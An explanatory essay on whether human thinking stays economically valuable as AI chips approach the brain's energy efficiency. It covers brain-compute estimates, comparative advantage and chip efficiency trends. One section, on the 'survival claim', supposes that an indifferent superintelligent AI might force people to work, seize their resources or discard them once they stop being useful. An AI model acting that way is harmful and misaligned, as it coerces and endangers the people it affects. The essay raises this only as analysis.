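# Will human thinking keep any comparative value as computing becomes more energy-efficient?

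## What is the argument from the brain's energy efficiency?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, buildings full of computer chips that use enough electricity to strain power grids. Some writers argue that because energy and chips are scarce, it would be wasteful to use them for thinking that a person can do with less energy. They conclude that this thinking will be left to people however capable AI becomes. A few expect that even an AI with no concern for people would keep them because their thinking uses so little energy.

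Science writers often contrast the brain's energy use with AI's. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power...* (2026), compares the brain's power use to a light bulb's. In the University of Virginia's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?*, the data scientist Jason Williamson warns that every large AI model "pushes the grid closer to its breaking point". Christopher Butler turns the contrast into an argument, in a passage that Raven quotes in *the thing we are frightened of is not close...* (2026). Butler writes that more than eight billion brains learn continuously from almost no data, repair themselves while running and last for decades, each on twenty watts. He thinks that cost per unit of capability will decide what AI becomes, and that AI is nowhere near the brain on this measure. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over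 its step from watts to cost, because the cost of thinking includes chips, buildings, food and rent as well as energy.

Dror Poleg's essay *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job* covers the economics. For fifty years, Poleg writes, software was cheap and human labor expensive, and people stayed busy only because software could not do most of their tasks. Poleg suggests that software might become far more capable but also scarce, whereas forecasts of mass unemployment assume that it will learn to do those tasks and stay abundant. Energy would then be the economy's "ultimate currency", because each extra unit would give an edge in advertising, finance or war. Owners of superhuman software would reserve it for work such as missile defense, cyber defense and vaccine development, and people would take back tasks that software does today, such as sorting email. Poleg compares this to the way productive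 people have always handed lower-value work to animals, machines and less productive people.

Poleg anticipates the objection that older, weaker AI models could do the trivial work cheaply. Poleg replies that any energy which might give someone an advantage in finance or warfare is too valuable to use on trivia, even with a weaker model. The strength of this reply depends on how much energy the weaker model would divert from the stronger one, and Poleg gives no figures. The essay ends with "Poleg's Paradox": if AI is superhuman, using it for tasks that people can do themselves wastes energy. In a postscript, Poleg says two AI models helped write the piece, and concedes that if AI is still available to help write newsletters, it is also still available to take people's jobs.

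Poleg never mentions that the brain runs on 20 watts, but the conclusion needs some comparison between the energy people and software use. If energy is scarce, giving a task to a person saves energy only if the person uses less than the software would, or if the person would have eaten the same amount anyway. Poleg does not choose between these readings. The first depends on how efficient brains are, and the second on whether the person's food counts as energy used for the task.

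### Energy and computing

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so a brain running at 20 watts uses 20 joules every second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used in an hour at one watt, or 3,600 joules. A brain uses about 480 Wh a day.

Engineers count a computer's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these steps done per second. Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule, the relevant measure of efficiency. For example, a chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts does 10^12 (a trillion) FLOP per joule. The noun "compute" means the computing capacity available to run AI.

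Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, because brains do not work by floating-point arithmetic. Researchers instead estimate brain-equivalent compute, which is the FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Dividing that estimate by the brain's power use of 20 watts gives its computing per joule. If the estimate is ten times too high, the brain will look ten times more efficient than it is.

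AI uses energy at two stages. Developers first train a model by adjusting it on large amounts of data, then run the trained model to produce answers, which they call inference. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used this distinction in February 2026 when an interviewer asked about AI's electricity use. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his answer that training a human also takes a lot of energy, about 20 years of life and food, on top of the evolution of everyone who came before. Altman said a fair comparison would be between the energy a person and a trained AI each use to answer a question, and that AI has "probably" already caught up by that measure. He had earlier put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, which is about 1,200 joules, or what a brain uses in one minute. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the figure predates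 OpenAI's GPT-5 model and that harder queries use more energy.

Altman measures energy per finished task rather than operations per joule. A machine that does fewer operations per joule than a brain can still finish a task on less energy if its software needs few enough operations. This is how pocket calculators have used less energy than brains on long division for decades. A chip that does more operations per joule than a brain can also use more energy on a task if its software is wasteful.

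### Advantage and cost

The economic half of the argument relies on the fact that the person who is better at a task isn't always the one who should do it. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* explains this with two roommates preparing a dinner for friends. One is a far better cook than the other but only a slightly better cleaner. If she spends the afternoon cleaning, they lose an excellent dinner and gain a slightly cleaner house, so they do better if she cooks and the other cleans.

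She has an absolute advantage in both jobs, because she can do more of each in the same time. Her roommate has a comparative advantage in cleaning, because he gives up less by doing it. What someone gives up is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same time or resources. The economist David Ricardo derived the principle in 1817, and Boudreaux's encyclopedia entry *Comparative Advantage* explains that it depends on ability at one good relative to another, not on absolute ability. The less able party therefore nearly always has something to offer. The exception, which James Mill noted in 1821, is when one side is better at everything by exactly the same proportion, so neither gains by trading.

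Applying this to AI requires knowing which resource each side is short of. People are short of time and AI is short of compute, according to a May 2026 essay on Econlib. The opportunity cost of using AI to sort email is therefore whatever else the same chips could have done in that time. Poleg makes the same kind of argument, but with energy as the scarce resource instead of chips.

The story of the roommates assumes that both will keep living in the house. That assumption may not hold for workers, because a person has a subsistence cost, the resources needed to keep them alive and able to work. The brain's 20 watts are only part of it. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that a whole person needs around 100 watts, not counting the energy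 needed to grow their food and heat their home. If a person's work is worth less than these resources would yield elsewhere, the person still has a comparative advantage but can't earn enough from it to live. A participant in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* calls this an advantage "only in theory".

In philosophy, a thing has instrumental value when it serves as a means to some other goal, as a hammer does for a carpenter. The argument from efficiency concerns only the instrumental value of human thinking. It doesn't rely on the common view that human beings also have value for their own sake.

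### Three separate claims

Writers who start from the brain's 20-watt power use often treat three claims as one. The efficiency claim, a matter of physics and engineering, is that brains do more computing per joule than machines. The wage claim, a matter of economics, is that people will therefore earn enough to live on in an economy full of AI. The survival claim is that a powerful AI, indifferent to people and unrestrained by law or markets, would keep them alive for their thinking.

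Suppose the brain is so much more efficient that a machine needs 20,000 watts, a thousand times the brain's power, to do one person's work. At an assumed price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine's electricity costs two dollars an hour, a wage nobody in a rich country can live on. Chips add to that cost, and how much they add is an empirical question, but the brain's energy efficiency does not by itself keep human wages up. Comparative advantage does not determine the wage either. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, the principle shows who should do which task to get the most output, "not what anyone gets paid".

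The claim that people would survive could be false even if the claim about the brain's efficiency is true. Trade benefits both sides only under certain conditions, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* names two that a superintelligent AI might not meet: it would have no need to pay people if it could force them to work, or if it could take their resources. Efficiency alone would also not be enough. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the same online material, argues that people would need to be the best available means to something the AI wanted.

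The wage claim does not depend on the efficiency claim. Poleg argues for continued human work without comparing brains with chips, and Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* relies on a limit to compute that does not apply to people. If chips are scarce enough, people could keep well-paid work even if their brains used more energy than the machines. Evidence that chips have become more efficient than the brain would therefore not be enough to show that wages will collapse.

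Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A chip that does more computing per joule than the brain, on a defensible estimate of brain-equivalent compute, would be evidence against the efficiency claim. Chips are improving and brains are not, so the claim could be true this year and false in twenty years. Whether chips face a physical limit therefore matters a great deal to any argument that the claim will stay true. Measurements of energy per finished task are also relevant, provided that the answers are equally good and both sides of the comparison count the same things. For example, comparing a brain alone with a whole data center favors the brain, while comparing twenty years of a person's meals with a single query favors the machine.

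Prices are the evidence for testing the wage claim. The claim would be hard to defend if AI could do most work equally well for less than a person's subsistence cost, and if builders could add compute fast enough to meet demand. It would gain support if compute stayed scarce and expensive, or if firms, as Poleg predicts, handed work back to people. Comparing the cost of the same piece of work done by AI and by people would be a better test than comparing a team's total spending on each. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) gives only the comparison of totals, quoting Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that compute costs his team far more than its employees do. His team works on deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and may need vast amounts of compute for work that no number of extra employees could do by hand. Even if people cost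 less for the same work, their pay might not cover food and rent.

The survival claim is harder to test, because no AI has yet been in a position to decide whether to keep humanity. Its supporters usually state it with conditions. *Thinking inside the rainforest* argues that an AI which cared about long-term resource efficiency and growth would use fewer resources by leaving many tasks to people, who repair themselves and live on local food in places where robots overheat and corrode. Much of that argument concerns bodies, so it would still hold if computers could match human thinking on less than the brain's 20 watts. It would fail if better robots or other AI systems could do the same work with fewer resources. The argument also has to address how people would be kept, since an AI that wanted only their thinking would have no reason to spend resources on their freedom or comfort. And it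 has to hold for as long as the AI lasts, because an AI that kept people only for their usefulness would have no reason to keep them once it had a better alternative.

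## How much computing does a human brain get from 20 watts?

Researchers know the brain's power use to within a few watts. Their estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, so nearly all of the uncertainty about how much computing the brain does per joule comes from those estimates.

### Where the 20 watts go

The 20-watt figure comes from measurements of metabolism. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 19 watts. Based on oxygen consumption, it estimates that the brain uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy, although the brain makes up only 2 percent of the body's weight. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 17 watts.

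The brain uses most of this energy to pump sodium out of neurons, the cells that carry its signals. This pumping maintains a voltage across each neuron's outer membrane. When a neuron fires, sodium rushes in and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down a long fiber to other neurons. At each connection, or synapse, the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The pumps then have to push the sodium out again. According to *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, this removal of sodium is the brain's largest use of energy.

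Gray and white matter use energy differently. Gray matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, uses about 70 percent of its energy for signaling, according to Jamadar and colleagues' energy budget. Synapses account for 49 percent and spikes for 9 percent. White matter, which is mainly long insulated fibers, uses only 18 percent for signaling and almost all of the rest to keep its cells charged and in repair. Older budgets attributed nearly half of the total to spikes, but *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that a spike lets in only 25 percent more sodium than the theoretical minimum, so those estimates were too high. Upkeep may use more energy than the budgets allow. Experiments that blocked the sodium pump found that about 45 percent of the brain's baseline energy goes to processes other than signaling, and *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat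 brain* reports that most of these are still unidentified.

Hard thinking barely changes the brain's total energy use. Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues noticed this more than half a century ago. According to *The restless brain*, a task often adds less than 5 percent, and Jamadar and colleagues reach about the same figure. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) explains that your brain uses nearly as much energy when you watch television after an exhausting day as it did at work.

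For most purposes, the full 20 watts is the better figure for judging the brain's efficiency, because the background activity keeps the brain ready to respond, and anyone who wanted to keep a brain for its thinking would have to supply all of that power. Concentrating adds about five percent, or one watt. If a person is going to be alive anyway, an hour of concentration therefore uses about one extra watt-hour, and counting only that extra energy makes the brain look twenty times more efficient.

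In 2021, the neuroscientists Levy and Calvert divided the human cortex's energy budget differently, into computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, and communication, in which it sends the result to other neurons. Jamadar and colleagues cite the result that long-range communication takes up to 35 times as much energy as local computation. At the upper limit, computation would use less than 3 percent of the energy spent on the two together. Counting only that small share as the energy the brain needs for computing would be misleading, because neither a brain nor a chip can do useful work without moving data, and chips also spend much of their energy on it.

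### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do.

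A shorter account of the same work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You could calculate how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce their signals. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP for each arrival. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case simple models leave out something important, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modeling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron,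 or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

This leaves out learning and the brain's slower chemical signals. Carlsmith thinks models of learning plausibly fit within the same range, but calls how much computing they need a significant source of uncertainty. He thinks the chemical signals probably add little, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computing that job requires to the whole brain. One such part is the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations a second would match it, assuming it only detects edges and motion. That scales up to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than this, and scaling up from neural networks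 that predict its output in more detail gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low, because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires.

The other candidate is the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes send. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP for each picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that a network fully as good as a person would need 100 times more, and that recognizing pictures takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. That puts the whole brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 3×10^17. Carlsmith describes the inputs as "very made-up", and changing either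 the 100 or the 1 percent tenfold changes the answer tenfold.

The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computing. Erasing one bit at a given temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could do about 7×10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, or about 10^19 FLOP/s with today's designs for multiplying numbers. This is not a strict limit for the brain, which doesn't have to work by erasing bits the way a computer does, but Carlsmith thinks the brain's work is unlikely to require more FLOP/s.

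The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and Carlsmith covers it only briefly. In a loose comparison, the AI researcher Paul Christiano found the brain no better at this than a V100, a graphics chip that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step in a standard test of supercomputers. Supercomputers have about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, which would put the brain at 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

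### What the numbers support

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. The mechanistic method gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17, and he finds the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers.

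The estimate assumes "the right software", and the report does not show that anyone knows how to write it. Developers have made much progress on software since 2020, but we can't tell from the best programs of 2026 how few operations a perfect one would need. FLOP/s also leaves out memory, which is often the bottleneck. A single chip could have enough FLOP/s to match a brain but too little memory to store what the brain knows. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times more than the largest of the 170 AI chips and systems in a survey.

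A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. At 10^13 FLOP/s it would get 5×10^11 FLOP per joule, and at 10^17 it would get 5×10^15. Using 17 watts instead of 20 would raise each figure by less than a fifth.

### Counting synaptic events

Olin-Ammentorp, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, uses a more direct method, counting how often spikes reach synapses. Neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, and the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Multiplying the two gives 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 synaptic events a second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule.

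The top of this range is close to Carlsmith's central figure of 50 trillion FLOP per joule. Both estimates start from the same synapse counts and similar firing rates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. They differ mainly in how much computation they assign to each synaptic event. Olin-Ammentorp counts it as one operation, while Carlsmith allows for as many as 100 FLOP.

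Either assumption could be wrong, because a synaptic event is more complicated than a multiplication. An artificial neural network multiplies each input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the results. A real synapse releases its chemicals with some probability, and its strength changes with use over seconds, days or years. Dendrites, the branches that receive the signals, combine them in complicated ways before they reach the cell body, and the timing of spikes can carry information too. If all of this matters for thinking, one event could be equivalent to many FLOP. Carlsmith cites a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues that used a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron. Modeling a whole brain that way might need 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times his central estimate.

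There are also good reasons to think that an event is worth less than one FLOP. Neurons are noisy and often do the same thing as their neighbors, so modeling every synapse may be unnecessary. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, an average neuron receives about 4,200 inputs a second but fires less than once, so some 6,000 events go into each spike. A designer starting from scratch might get the same spike from far fewer, but evolution had to build the brain out of living cells that grow from a limited set of genes, fit inside a skull and survive on the food available.

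Carlsmith adds that the same counting method could overestimate what an ordinary computer does. Someone who didn't know how a pocket calculator worked might try to model the electrical behavior of every transistor in it. Reproducing a single addition this way would take an enormous number of FLOP, far more arithmetic than the calculator itself does. Similarly, much of the chemistry in a synapse may help the cell do its job but be unnecessary in software that did the same job.

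Comparing synaptic events with the 64-bit operations common in scientific computing makes chips look less energy-efficient than they are. The size of a synapse can store about 4.7 bits, which is close to the 4-bit numbers that some AI chips now use, and low-precision arithmetic takes much less energy than 64-bit arithmetic.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers simply adopt a round number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and says that published estimates run from 10^15 to 10^17 and that the question has no canonical answer. A table in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at about 10^18 operations a second.

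The most ambitious new estimate is also far higher than Carlsmith's. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) model groups of neurons as spheres arranged to use as little energy as possible, and calculate the brain's maximum computing power as 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s by one method and 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s by another. They also conclude that the brain is close to the Landauer limit, a claim similar to Jacob Cannell's in *Brain Efficiency*. In a commentary in the same journal, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, Wang (2026) calls the results "truly astonishing" and repeats them without testing them.

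*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), an earlier paper that uses the same model, gives the inputs. The lower maximum counts each firing of a neuron as up to 10,000 FLOP and assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire up to 2,000 times a second, which is as fast as they can recover between spikes. Real neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, nearly 3,000 times less often. At that rate, with 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing, the same formula gives 6×10^13 to 6×10^14 FLOP/s, a little below Carlsmith's central estimate.

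The higher maximum depends instead on the assumption that the brain can store 7.5×10^18 bytes and work through all of them in 50 milliseconds. That is thousands of times more storage than the previous highest estimate, which came from measurements of synapses. Both maximums describe the model's limits, and neither is a good reason to raise an estimate of how much computing a brain does while it thinks.

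The table divides each estimate by 20 watts.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 5×10^11 |
| Olin-Ammentorp, synaptic events | 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 | 3.5×10^12 to 3.5×10^13 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 5×10^13 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 5×10^14 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 5×10^15 |
| Ma and Guo, maximum | 1.72×10^18 to 6.24×10^18 | 8.6×10^16 to 3.1×10^17 |

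The most defensible range is still Carlsmith's, from 5×10^11 to 5×10^15 FLOP per joule, with 5×10^13 in the middle, though the true figure could lie outside it. The range is wide enough to change whether a chip is more efficient than the brain. If the brain is at the bottom of the range, a chip that does 10^12 FLOP per joule is twice as efficient. The same chip would have to improve 50-fold to match the middle figure and 5,000-fold to match the top.

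## How fast is computing per joule improving, and when does it pass the brain?

Engineers have improved computing per joule by far more than 50-fold since the 1940s. But the rate of improvement has varied a lot, and a modest change in it can move the date when chips pass the brain by a decade or more.

### Koomey's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues published efficiency figures for computers going back to ENIAC, a vacuum-tube machine from 1946. They found that computing per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years, a pattern now called Koomey's law. Koomey later reanalyzed the data and found that this pace had ended around 2000, and that each doubling since then had taken a little over two and a half years. A 50-fold gain takes about nine years at the old rate and about fifteen at the newer one.

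Progress slowed mainly because Dennard scaling stopped working. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described this rule in 1974. The energy it takes to flip a transistor, a tiny electrical switch, is roughly its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. If engineers make every dimension 30 percent smaller, the capacitance falls by 30 percent, and Dennard's group showed that the voltage can fall by 30 percent too. The energy per flip is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third of what it was.

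Although the smaller transistor switches about 1.4 times as fast, it uses half the power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so each square millimeter gives off the same amount of heat. For decades, chipmakers could therefore make each generation of chips faster and denser without overheating them.

The operating voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. A transistor needs a minimum voltage, called its threshold, to turn on, and it leaks a little current even when it is off. At room temperature, every 60 to 100 millivolt reduction in the threshold increases this leak about tenfold. By around 2005 the leaks wasted so much power that chipmakers could no longer lower the operating voltage much, and it has stayed somewhat below one volt since. Without a lower voltage, a 30 percent shrink saves about 30 percent of the energy per flip instead of two-thirds.

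### The trend in AI chips

Chip designers responded partly by specializing. A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy fetching instructions and moving data, and little on arithmetic. AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, so a chip built for that job can spend much more of its energy on arithmetic.

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, covers graphics processing units (GPUs), which now do most AI work, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). At 40 percent a year, efficiency doubles about every two years, which is faster than the general trend after 2000 but slower than Koomey's original law. According to the analysis, Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, performs 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 binary digits. Meta's MTIA chip performs 2.1×10^12 FLOP per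 joule but has less than a fifth of the H100's speed.

The 40 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning doubled only every three years, or about 26 percent growth a year. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which chip the trend starts from. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. Its P100 of 2016 and V100 of 2017 both use up to 300 watts, but the V100 does nearly six times as many 16-bit operations a second, based on the speeds in Epoch AI's list of chips. Efficiency grew by about 60 percent a year from the P100 to the H100, but by only about 26 percent a year from the V100 to the H100. Projecting a trend that includes the 2017 jump assumes, in effect, that designers will keep finding improvements of that size.

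### The newest chips

Each chip's peak FLOP per joule is its peak speed divided by its rated power. The speeds in this table come from Epoch AI, except for that of Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, which comes from the hardware site Wccftech. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the rated power of the A100, the H100 and Google's TPU v6e. Rubin's power comes from AgentWiki, a weaker source than the others, which lists 1,800 to 2,300 watts depending on the setting, so the table uses 2,000. The power figures for the other Nvidia chips are the company's ratings.

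| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Rated watts | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.2×10^14 | 300 | 4×10^11 |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1×10^14 | 400 | 7.8×10^11 |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9×10^14 | 700 | 1.4×10^12 |
| TPU v6e | 2024 | 9.2×10^14 | 380 | 2.4×10^12 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.2×10^15 | 1,000 | 2.2×10^12 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.5×10^15 | 1,100 to 1,400 | 1.8×10^12 to 2.3×10^12 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4×10^15 | about 2,000 | 2×10^12 |

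In 16-bit arithmetic, computing per joule has almost stopped improving since 2024. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 but uses nearly three times the power, so it does only about 1.4 times as much computation per joule, a gain of 9 percent a year over four years. If the gain had been 40 percent a year, a chip in 2026 would do about 5.4×10^12 FLOP per joule. Rubin does well under half of that.

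Nvidia has focused instead on speeding up lower-precision arithmetic. SemiAnalysis finds that Rubin does about 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations a second as the GB200, a version of the B200, but only 1.6 times as many 16-bit ones. The flat 16-bit figures therefore partly reflect a design choice and don't show that manufacturing has stopped improving.

Shorter numbers save energy because they take less work to multiply and move. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications, while two four-digit numbers take 16. A chip's multiplying circuits shrink in much the same way, and moving a number with a quarter of the digits takes about a quarter of the energy. At 2,000 watts, Rubin does about 8.8×10^12 operations per joule in 8-bit arithmetic and 1.75×10^13 in 4-bit.

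Rubin's 4-bit figure is a 12-fold gain over the H100's 16-bit figure. The switch to shorter numbers accounts for a factor of nearly nine, and everything else for the remaining 1.4. In 8-bit arithmetic, which both chips can do, the gain is about threefold in four years, or about a third each year. That is close to Epoch AI's trend.

It is debatable whether 4-bit operations should count in a comparison with the brain. Four bits is close to what a synapse stores, and developers can run many trained models on 4-bit numbers with little loss of quality. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s also doesn't depend on 16-bit precision. On the other hand, training usually needs more precise numbers for at least some of its steps. Designers also can't repeat this gain for long, because after going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, they can halve the length only twice more before reaching a single bit.

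### Why peak figures mislead

Peak FLOP/s is the speed of a chip whose arithmetic circuits are never idle. In practice they are often idle until data arrives. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Rubin can read 22 terabytes a second, according to AgentWiki. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip can read 4.4×10^13 weights a second. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip can do 8.8×10^13 FLOP/s. Rubin's peak in 4-bit arithmetic is 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s, so a chip serving one user this way would run at about one four-hundredth of its peak while still drawing much of its rated power.

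Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. This works less well when every user has a long conversation or a large set of documents, because the chip also has to read each user's material separately. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip built around faster memory access, explains that the long outputs of models that reason before answering leave more of a GPU's circuits idle and raise the energy used for each answer. A brain has less of this problem because its synapses both store and process information.

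Large models also don't fit on one chip. Even on the low estimate, matching the memory of the brain's synapses would take about 200 Rubins. Sending data between chips uses more energy than moving it within a chip, and every chip has to wait for the slowest message. Chips also sit idle when few people are using the service.

GPUs use only about 40 percent of the power in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Other processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling use the rest. Counting the whole data center's power lowers Rubin's 16-bit figure from 2×10^12 to 8×10^11 FLOP per joule, barely above the low estimate for the brain.

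Peak figures make chips look more efficient than they are, but they can also understate how fast chips are improving. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AgentPerf, which counts how many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) a system can serve per megawatt at a given speed. Forkast reports that a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips served about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. The two chips' peak 16-bit efficiency differs by a factor of 1.6 at most, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as memory, links between chips, numbers with fewer bits, and software.

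The Blackwell system served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second. That is about 11 watts per agent, roughly half of what a brain uses. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent gets as much done as a person, so this result doesn't show that the system has overtaken the brain. A system with eight AMD chips served 3,551 agents per megawatt, or about 280 watts each. Artificial Analysis put that system together itself, and AMD's engineers might have made it serve more agents.

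Nvidia reports an even larger gain for its next generation. In the company's own measurements of coding agents, Rubin systems produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the Blackwell Ultra system (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). It would be a mistake to multiply this by the 20-fold gain from AgentPerf and claim a 600-fold improvement in two generations, because the tests differ and both figures are best cases.

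Epoch AI has tried to measure this kind of progress more consistently with its Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li (2026) introduced the index in November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that it is needed because gains in inference can be much larger than gains in raw speed. Li (2026) applies the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

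Both numbers are totals that include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures efficiency. Dividing one by the other removes most of that growth. On average, each unit of 8-bit compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If 8-bit compute per joule also rose by a third, agent work per joule more than doubled.

That pace can't last indefinitely. A chip that does 5 percent of its peak arithmetic can gain at most 20-fold from better memory and links, and after that, the peak itself has to rise. So a date calculated from peak figures is the earliest at which a chip could match the brain operation for operation, at a given rate of growth. Software that needs fewer operations could still let a machine finish a task on less energy than the brain before then.

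### Calculating the crossover

If the brain is *G* times as efficient as a chip, and chip efficiency improves by a fraction *r* each year, chips catch up after ln(*G*) / ln(1 + *r*) years. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, about 36 times as many as the H100's 1.4×10^12. At 40 percent improvement a year from 2022, chips would close that gap in ln(36) / ln(1.4), or about 11 years, reaching the brain's efficiency in 2033.

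If the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 FLOP/s, the A100 passed it in computing per joule in 2020. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the H100's successors would pass it around 2046, about 24 years after the H100. Each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's compute delays the date by about seven years.

Starting from Rubin instead of the H100, the crossover date depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the brain is still 25 times more efficient, and chips pass it in 2036. That is three years later than the date calculated from the H100, because Rubin is behind the trend. In 4-bit arithmetic, the brain is less than three times more efficient, and chips pass it in about 2029.

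All of this compares a chip with a brain on its own. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts, and people use energy for much more than staying alive. The world uses roughly 600 exajoules (6×10^20 joules) a year, or about 2,300 watts per person. At the other extreme, a person who would be alive anyway uses only about one extra watt to concentrate. The table gives the crossover year for each figure, assuming 40 percent growth in every column but the last.

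| Power counted for the person | Brain-equivalent FLOP/s | FLOP per joule to beat | From H100, 16-bit | From Rubin, 16-bit | From Rubin, 4-bit | From Rubin, 16-bit, 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 10^13 | 5×10^11 | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Brain, 20 W | 10^15 | 5×10^13 | 2033 | 2036 | 2029 | 2044 |
| Brain, 20 W | 10^17 | 5×10^15 | 2046 | 2049 | 2043 | 2069 |
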